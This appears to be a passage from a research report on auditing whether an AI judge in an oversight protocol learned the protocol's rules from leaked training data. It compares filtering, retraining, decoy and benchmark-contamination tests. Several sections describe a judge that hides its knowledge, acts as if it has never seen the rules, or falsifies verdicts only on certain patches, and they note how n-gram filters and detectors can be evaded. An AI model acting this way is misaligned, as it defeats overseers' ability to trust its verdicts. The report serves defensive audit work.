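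The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. A judge could probably also use Alder's rules if they were in its prompt.

### How completely filtering removes knowledge

A model can still know about a subject after text on it has been filtered from its training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models at Anthropic with and without text that a classifier had flagged as useful for making weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about the subject from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filtered model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so an auditor would be wrong to use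 it as an example of a model without the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a much larger effect by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The largest one predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. This difference matters for an oversight protocol because a long post about something else could include one of the protocol's rules in a single sentence.

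Filters also flag documents that aren't about the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that found 98% of the documents it was meant to remove, but only 44% of those it flagged were about the subject. A filter for Alder could be far more precise by searching for the name, but it would miss a forum comment that describes the rules without naming the protocol.

The closest work to withholding a protocol is by researchers at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research. They filtered oversight-related material out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models knew significantly less about that material but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

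### Learning speed as evidence

Another version of the retraining test measures how quickly the judge learns the protocol, since a judge that already knows it should need fewer training steps. Deeb and Roger object that the number of steps means little without a reliable baseline. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model in four ways to suppress a secret, and training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps. The unedited model also needed two steps, so one to three was not unusually fast. To tell whether three steps is fast for Alder, the auditor has to know how many steps the same judge needs to learn a decoy of the same length.

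Comparing two different models can be misleading. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed how fast the *Deep Ignorance* models learned without changing what they knew. A language model repeatedly multiplies numbers produced by two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 doesn't change the products or the model's answers. But training then affects the two sets differently, so the model may learn faster or slower.

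Rosati and colleagues trained the models on questions about the filtered subject for 293 steps and tested them on other questions:

| Model | Accuracy after 293 steps |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed more than half of the gap between the original models, and slowing the unfiltered model reversed the gap. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little to prevent relearning. This conclusion seems too strong for three short runs per model, given that O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps. The short runs do show that slow learning doesn't prove ignorance. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by comparing Alder with decoys on copies of the same judge, because every copy starts with the same weights.

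### Models taught an invented protocol

Filtering gives an auditor a model that should lack the knowledge. The auditor can also train a copy of the judge on documents, written by another model, about the rules of a decoy protocol, to measure how often a test detects knowledge that the model has.

*AuditBench* (2026) used this method to give models known behaviours for testing auditors' tools. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote an invented background story and about 10 key facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku then wrote 40,000 documents based on the story and facts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar method with 75 types of document for each fact, 40 ideas for each type and between 1 and 10 documents for each idea, or about 16,500 documents per fact on average.

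For a decoy called Hazel, the documents might include a training manual, an engineer's complaint about being caught by the limit, and a news item about a withdrawn judge. The variety helps the model learn the rules themselves, not just one wording of them.

The training doesn't always work. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered models more ignorant by training them on documents with false biology. This often raised the models' scores on real biology, perhaps because the documents made them better at picking up clues in the questions. The auditor should check that the trained copy has learned Hazel's numbers before using it to measure anything.

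That check should cover using the rules as well as stating them. One researcher fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 417 invented documents that described what prompts look like in evaluation and in deployment (ordinary use) but gave no labelled examples. The researcher then gave the models two kinds of test based on the Situational Awareness Dataset. None of the models improved significantly at saying whether a prompt came from evaluation or deployment. The second kind of test required them to behave differently depending on which it was, and GPT-4o improved on both versions of it and the Llama chat model on one.

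If the result carries over, a judge could learn to act differently under a check from a description of it, without getting better at saying when it is being checked. But the evidence is limited. GPT-4o was already good at identifying the prompts, so the training may only have brought out an existing ability. Training on real research papers about evaluations either did not help the models or made them slightly worse, perhaps because the papers contained little relevant information.

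### Measuring a test's error rates

When the auditor already knows whether each model has the knowledge, they can measure two rates for any test, from direct questions to linear probes. The *detection rate* is how often the test reports the knowledge when the model has it, and the *false-positive rate* is how often the test reports it when the model doesn't.

Suppose the auditor invents 40 protocols, picks 20 at random and adds them to a model's training data. The test flags 14 of those 20 and 1 of the 20 left out, so its detection rate is 70% and its false-positive rate is 5%. If the auditor had put the chance that Alder was in the training data at 30%, a positive result would raise that estimate to 86% and a negative one would lower it to 12%.

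With so few protocols, both rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from almost 0 to 25%, and if the true rate were 25%, a positive result would raise the estimate only to 55%. The auditor can narrow this interval without more training by testing more protocols that were kept out of the training data. If the test flagged 10 of 200 such protocols, the interval would be about 2% to 9%. This would still be the rate across different texts in one model, which Zhang and colleagues argue, for membership tests, isn't the same as the rate across different training runs.

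The best existing example of this design is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of models for studying memorisation. The models come in pairs, with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, invented biographies and test questions added. They decided at random whether each of these texts would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

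The experimenters knew exactly what each model had trained on, so they could see which tests failed to detect it. For Wikipedia passages that appeared four times, the average loss was noticeably lower in one of the 8-billion-parameter models, but a test of exact completion found no difference until the passages had appeared 16 times. For biographies that appeared 16 times, the same model identified missing details almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name. The auditor should therefore measure the detection rate separately for each form of question.

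Memorisation also depended on when the researchers added the texts. A model trained on them only during the first quarter of training hadn't memorised them by the end, while one trained on them only during the last quarter memorised more than one trained on them throughout. A detection rate measured on a copy that has just been trained on the protocol could therefore greatly overstate the chance of detecting a leak from early in pretraining.

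For biographies that appeared many times, the larger model could sometimes recall more from the name alone if it had trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies. So if the suspected leak is a forum discussion, the auditor should teach the invented protocols through discussions as well.

### Costs and stand-ins

Every retraining test requires a copy of the weights or a developer willing to run the training for the auditor. Retraining a small model takes relatively little computing. O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs took about 17 hours on two specialised AI processors. Deeb and Roger used far less data but did 12 runs, trying six training settings on each of two splits of the facts. Doing the same for Alder and 19 decoys would take 240 runs, and each would need much more computing on a large judge.

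Training a comparison model from scratch takes far more computing. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 processor-hours, roughly 460 times as many as one of the long retraining runs, and the computing contract for the project's pretraining came to $476,000. Those models are far smaller than current frontier judges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes experiments with pretraining data as error-prone and slow to give feedback. A developer is therefore unlikely to train a large judge again from scratch just to find out whether it knows a two-page document.

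The affordable alternatives are small models and fine-tuned copies, but both may be poor stand-ins for the real judge. *Hubble* found that larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions, so a small model could make a test look less sensitive than it would be on the real judge. Training on more data had the opposite effect. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, and Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. An auditor can't assume that the effects of model size and training data cancel out.

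Fine-tuned copies may make a leaked protocol seem easier or harder to detect than it is. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that make a protocol unusually easy to find in a model's activations, and 40,000 documents give a model far more exposure to it than one leaked page would. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, though, retraining recovered much less fine-tuned knowledge than pretrained knowledge with two of the three unlearning methods. It may be better to continue pretraining an earlier checkpoint of the judge on ordinary text that includes a few copies of each invented protocol. The model would still see the protocols late in training, when it is most likely to remember them, so the auditor should treat the measured detection rate as optimistic for an older leak.

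## How these tests compare with detecting benchmark contamination

Researchers developed several of the methods in the earlier sections to detect *benchmark contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring and comparing models. If a model scores 80%, its developer wants to know how much of that score comes from skill and how much from exposure to the questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026) write in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that earlier work reported score inflation of between a few and 20 percentage points.

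Exposure to test items doesn't always raise a model's score. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorising a test item and exploiting it, which means using the memorised item to answer. A model can memorise an item without exploiting it, just as a judge can know a protocol without ever acting on it.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for a benchmark's text. The usual method is to list every run of *n* consecutive words (an n-gram) in the test questions and remove training documents that contain any of them. Runs of 13 words are a common choice, which *MixtureVitae* (2025) traces to work from 2020.

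Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) used such a filter in *MiST* when training cybersecurity models. They converted all the text to lower case, removed punctuation, and deleted any training sample that shared even one 13-gram with the benchmarks, which contained about 467,000 different 13-grams. The units were apparently words, because they applied the filter before splitting the text into tokens. They had also removed source records that the benchmark questions came from, such as particular vulnerability reports. Together, these steps removed about 3.78% of the samples.

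*K2-Horizon* (2026) searched for runs of eight, but gave rare runs more weight and required a closer match for short questions. The highest contamination rate it found in any part of its data was 0.026% of documents. The MiST figure is probably so much higher because cybersecurity benchmarks and training sets draw on the same public records, and because one match was enough for removal.

Both teams acknowledge that their filters miss paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for paraphrases in the training data of the open Olmo models by comparing embeddings and checking the closest matches. Most test items had at least one paraphrase in the data, and published filtering methods removed few of them.

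Outsiders can search only training data that the developer has made public. Infini-gram, a public search tool, counts how often a sequence of words appears in several such collections. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) used it to search OLMo 2's training data for problems from MATH-500, a set of maths problems. For 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough (53%), a 15-word sequence from the middle of the problem appeared in the data, typically three times. In a large collection of general web text, the share was only 8.1%. Most of the copies were in data chosen for its maths content, so a search of the web pages alone would have missed them.

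### Asking a model to complete test items

Golchin and Surdeanu's *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) introduced an early test for models whose training data is secret. In *guided prompting*, the tester gives a model the name of the dataset and the first part of an item, and asks for the rest. The tester then repeats the request without the name. If the model's answer is closer to the original when it has the name, it was probably trained on the dataset.

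A simpler version gives the model the first part of a benchmark problem and checks whether it completes the rest exactly. Anand cites an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do this for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the words. To measure false alarms, Anand ran the test on seven open models with 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Half the problems were newer than all the models. No model produced an exact match when given the first 60% of a problem, but 8.6% of attempts succeeded when given 80%, because AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n".

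Short endings also caused trouble on MATH-500, where Anand used a looser score for overlapping wording. The test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left to complete, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left.

Anand's remedy is to count a match only if models from other families do badly on the same problem. This lowered the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. But it would miss a problem that every family had memorised.

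Another variant hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) says that success is strong evidence of memorisation, because nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option from the question. Even so, the paper says that models could probably guess some of the options in its own newly written questions because those options followed a pattern.

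### Testing for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to test for contamination. Most benchmarks would work equally well in any order, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically favour the published one. A model trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability.

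Suppose a benchmark has three questions, published in the order A, B, C. The tester joins the questions together in each of the six possible orders and records the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text:

| Order | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (published) | −90.1 |
| B, C, A | −91.8 |
| A, C, B | −92.4 |
| C, A, B | −92.9 |
| B, A, C | −93.0 |
| C, B, A | −93.5 |

The published order ranks first, but that would happen by chance one time in six, so the *p*-value is about 0.17. A real benchmark has too many possible orders to score them all, so the tester scores random shuffles and calculates *p* in the same way as for decoy passages in a completion probe. If 2 of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, *p* is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.03.

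With 99 shuffles, *p* can never be lower than 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore also divided each benchmark into 50 sections, compared the published order of each section with the average of its shuffles, and tested whether the differences were above zero overall. They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training data included ten test sets, each added between 1 and 100 times. In their presentation of the work, they report detecting every set that appeared at least ten times and about half of those that appeared two to four times.

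The test controls its false-positive rate well, which is rare among contamination tests. But as *Excess Separability* points out, it detects only contamination by the file as a whole. It misses paraphrases and items that entered the training data one at a time.

### Comparing original and rewritten questions

A model with the relevant skill should do about as well on a paraphrased question as on the original, while one that has memorised the wording should do worse. Xiao and Cheng checked this comparison using results from 74 Llama 2 models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. Their measure was:

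Effect = (original score − paraphrase score) for the model − the same difference for the base model

Subtracting the base model's difference matters a great deal. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right ending for a passage, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because rewriting had made the questions harder.

The average effect was 18.7 percentage points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 for models trained only on the legitimate practice questions. The comparison did not detect models trained on the paraphrases (−9.1), but comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions did (+33.4). *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), which tested models that answer questions about images, found that changing the content of questions as well as their wording also detected models trained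 on paraphrases.

Xiao and Cheng then compared 47 public models. Rankings based on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination seems to have raised these models' scores by similar amounts, so it hardly affected their ranking.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and contamination.

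Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the bug report.

These flaws helped to reveal the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

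OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, correct fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One model rated how much each reply revealed. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

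The published examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 reproduced a short fix after a hint that the code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". A good programmer could have guessed most of it, although the fix also checks for a missing password, which the hint doesn't mention. Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment word for word, but the comment was already in the project's code before the fix, so the model could have learned it there. Gemini's reply is the most convincing because the model identified the bug and gave the corrected code from little more than the task's ID.

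Even that reply doesn't show that Google trained the model on the benchmark file. The ID contains the number of the original change on GitHub, so the model could have learned everything from the project's public history. This hardly matters for OpenAI's purpose, because the score is inflated either way.

The post doesn't give the number of tasks each model could reproduce. It does include a rough comparison with SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

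### Contamination after reinforcement learning

Later training can make contamination harder to detect without removing its effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers. They then trained it on other questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has a model write several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones.

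Before GRPO, average loss separated the leaked questions from the rest with an AUC of 0.755. Afterwards the AUC was 0.613, and a longer run of 156 steps brought it close to guessing. The contaminated model kept much of its advantage:

| Average score on the six benchmarks | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on leaked questions | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Not trained on leaked questions | 38.4% | 40.5% |
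| Difference in percentage points | 8.8 | 5.0 |

The researchers traced the lower AUC to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits the effect of unusual answers on an update. When they removed clipping from GRPO, the AUC fell by only 0.022.

They also fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions paired with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detection methods did little better than guessing. The training had also made the models more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, so confidence no longer set the leaked ones apart.

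Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, measured how contamination affects scores, whereas the other team mainly measured how well detectors worked. Kocyigit and Yildirim put five copies of two test sets near the start of 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After fine-tuning or GRPO on legitimate practice questions, a gap of 2 to 4 percentage points opened up in almost every case. The two teams' findings can both be true, although they seem opposed at first, because reinforcement learning could help a model use what it has learned while also making the exposure harder to detect.

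A developer may use reinforcement learning to improve a judge's grading, so the auditor should test the finished judge and, if possible, a checkpoint from before that training. The loss of detection seen in the GRPO experiments may not carry over to tests on a protocol's text, because those experiments scored answers that the models had written themselves.

Exposure can also come from reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) created a test for this by adding half the problems from two years of the AIME to a model's reinforcement learning data. A judge that learned from rewards on planted patches would have been exposed in a similar way.

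### Answers found during a test

A model with a search tool can find answers it never trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web while answering medical questions. They distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and the answer.

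In 39 cases on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, the main agent's accuracy rose from 8% just before it found the answer to 90% just after. Finding only the question didn't consistently help. The researchers estimate that search inflated scores by up to 4%.

A commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers can't have added much. Another agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers to the same questions, apparently because it searches a restricted set of sources such as medical papers. But on a benchmark whose questions came from those papers, its leakage rate was 78%. A judge that can search only the developer's internal files could likewise find the protocol there.

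### Which methods carry over to a protocol

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of items with fixed answers, and a model that has seen them tends to score higher. The example protocol has three rules, which a forum user could paraphrase in one sentence. The judge gets no score for knowing the rules, and that knowledge may affect its verdicts only on certain patches.

The planted patches are different, because they have known verdicts and so form a small benchmark of their own. If the developer reuses them, the auditor can apply the methods above to them with little change. For the rules, the methods compare as follows:

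| Method | Does it carry over? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | With changes | Search for shorter runs of words, the protocol's name and paraphrases |
| Guided prompting | With changes | Score only the arbitrary details and compare with decoys |
| Order test | Fails for a short protocol | Three rules have only six orders, and some make more sense than others |
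| Original against rewritten items | With changes | Compare verdicts on planted and ordinary patches |
| Questioning by another model | With changes | Run the questioner privately, because it needs the whole protocol, and have it question the judge about decoys too |
| Checking what the judge retrieved | Carries over | Search the judge's logs for the protocol |

A canary string also works for an oversight protocol if the developer adds it before the document leaks. Membership scores can be used on the protocol's text but not on its rules.

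The standard filter, which looks for matching runs of 13 words, is easy to defeat. The sentence "The developer withdraws any judge that is wrong on more than 3 of 50 planted items" has 16 words, and all four of its 13-word runs include "judge", so a copy that said "grader" instead wouldn't match. A search for eight-word runs would still find the sentence after any single-word substitution, because its first eight words and last eight don't overlap. A developer cleaning a huge training set has to avoid runs so short that they would delete many harmless documents, but an auditor looking for one protocol can read the matches and discard the harmless ones. The auditor can also compare embeddings to find a forum comment about the protocol.

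Short endings can cause false alarms in guided prompting. "More than 3 of 50 planted items" is seven words long, within the range where Anand found most of the false alarms. Most of those occurred because the start of the problem made the ending predictable, but the rest of the protocol's sentence doesn't determine the numbers 3 and 50. Comparing the judge with models from other developers is less useful, because a protocol that leaked onto the web may be in their training data too.

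The order test could work for a longer protocol, such as the version of Alder with separate planting rates for 40 kinds of patch, but only if the developer listed the kinds in random order when writing the document. Even then, the test would probably miss a single leaked copy. Oren and colleagues missed about half of the test sets that appeared two to four times in the training data, and those sets were much longer.

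The developer can adapt the comparison of original and rewritten questions by having people check some ordinary patches after the judge has graded them. Suppose the judge grades all 50 planted patches correctly but gets 20 of 200 ordinary ones wrong. If it were equally likely to misgrade either kind, all 20 errors would fall on ordinary patches only about 1% of the time. But planted patches may be easier to grade, as the original HellaSwag questions were easier to answer, so the developer should check this by having a model that can't know the protocol grade the same 250 patches.

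If the judge still shows a larger gap than the other model, it probably treats planted patches differently, whether it learned to do so from the protocol or from rewards. Finding no gap is weak evidence that the judge doesn't know the protocol, because a judge that falsified its verdicts only on changes to login code might have few chances to do so in a random sample of 200.

Xiao and Cheng's reassuring result about rankings doesn't help here either, because the limit of 3 errors in 50 is a fixed pass mark. If exposure raised every judge's score on planted patches equally, the developer could still tell which judge was best, but judges that should fail could all pass.

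### Who might be hiding something

Contamination tests are mostly meant to detect accidental contamination. Oren and colleagues limit their claims to test sets that accidentally get past a developer's filters, and say it would be nearly impossible to catch a developer who hid an encrypted copy of a test set in a model's weights. Xiao and Cheng also warn that a dishonest developer can evade existing detection methods. Both warnings are about cheating by the developer, who benefits from a high score, and the tests rely on the assumption that the model itself isn't concealing anything.

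In an audit of a judge, the developer may want the truth while the judge hides what it knows. A model that has seen a benchmark's answers scores higher by using them, and GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible tasks first drew attention to its exposure. A judge, by contrast, gains nothing by reciting the protocol, and one that wanted to exploit the rules would do best to act as if it had never seen them.

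Unlike searching the training data or the judge's logs, guided prompting depends on the judge's cooperation, because a judge could deliberately complete a sentence with the wrong number. The order test uses the probabilities the judge assigns to a text, which are probably harder to control than a written reply. But none of the contamination experiments above used a model that was trying to hide its knowledge, so they don't show how much harder the probabilities are to control.

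An outside auditor may have to suspect the developer as well, for instance if the developer needs the judge to pass before it can release a product. The auditor should then search the training data themselves, since the developer could leave out the files that contain the protocol.
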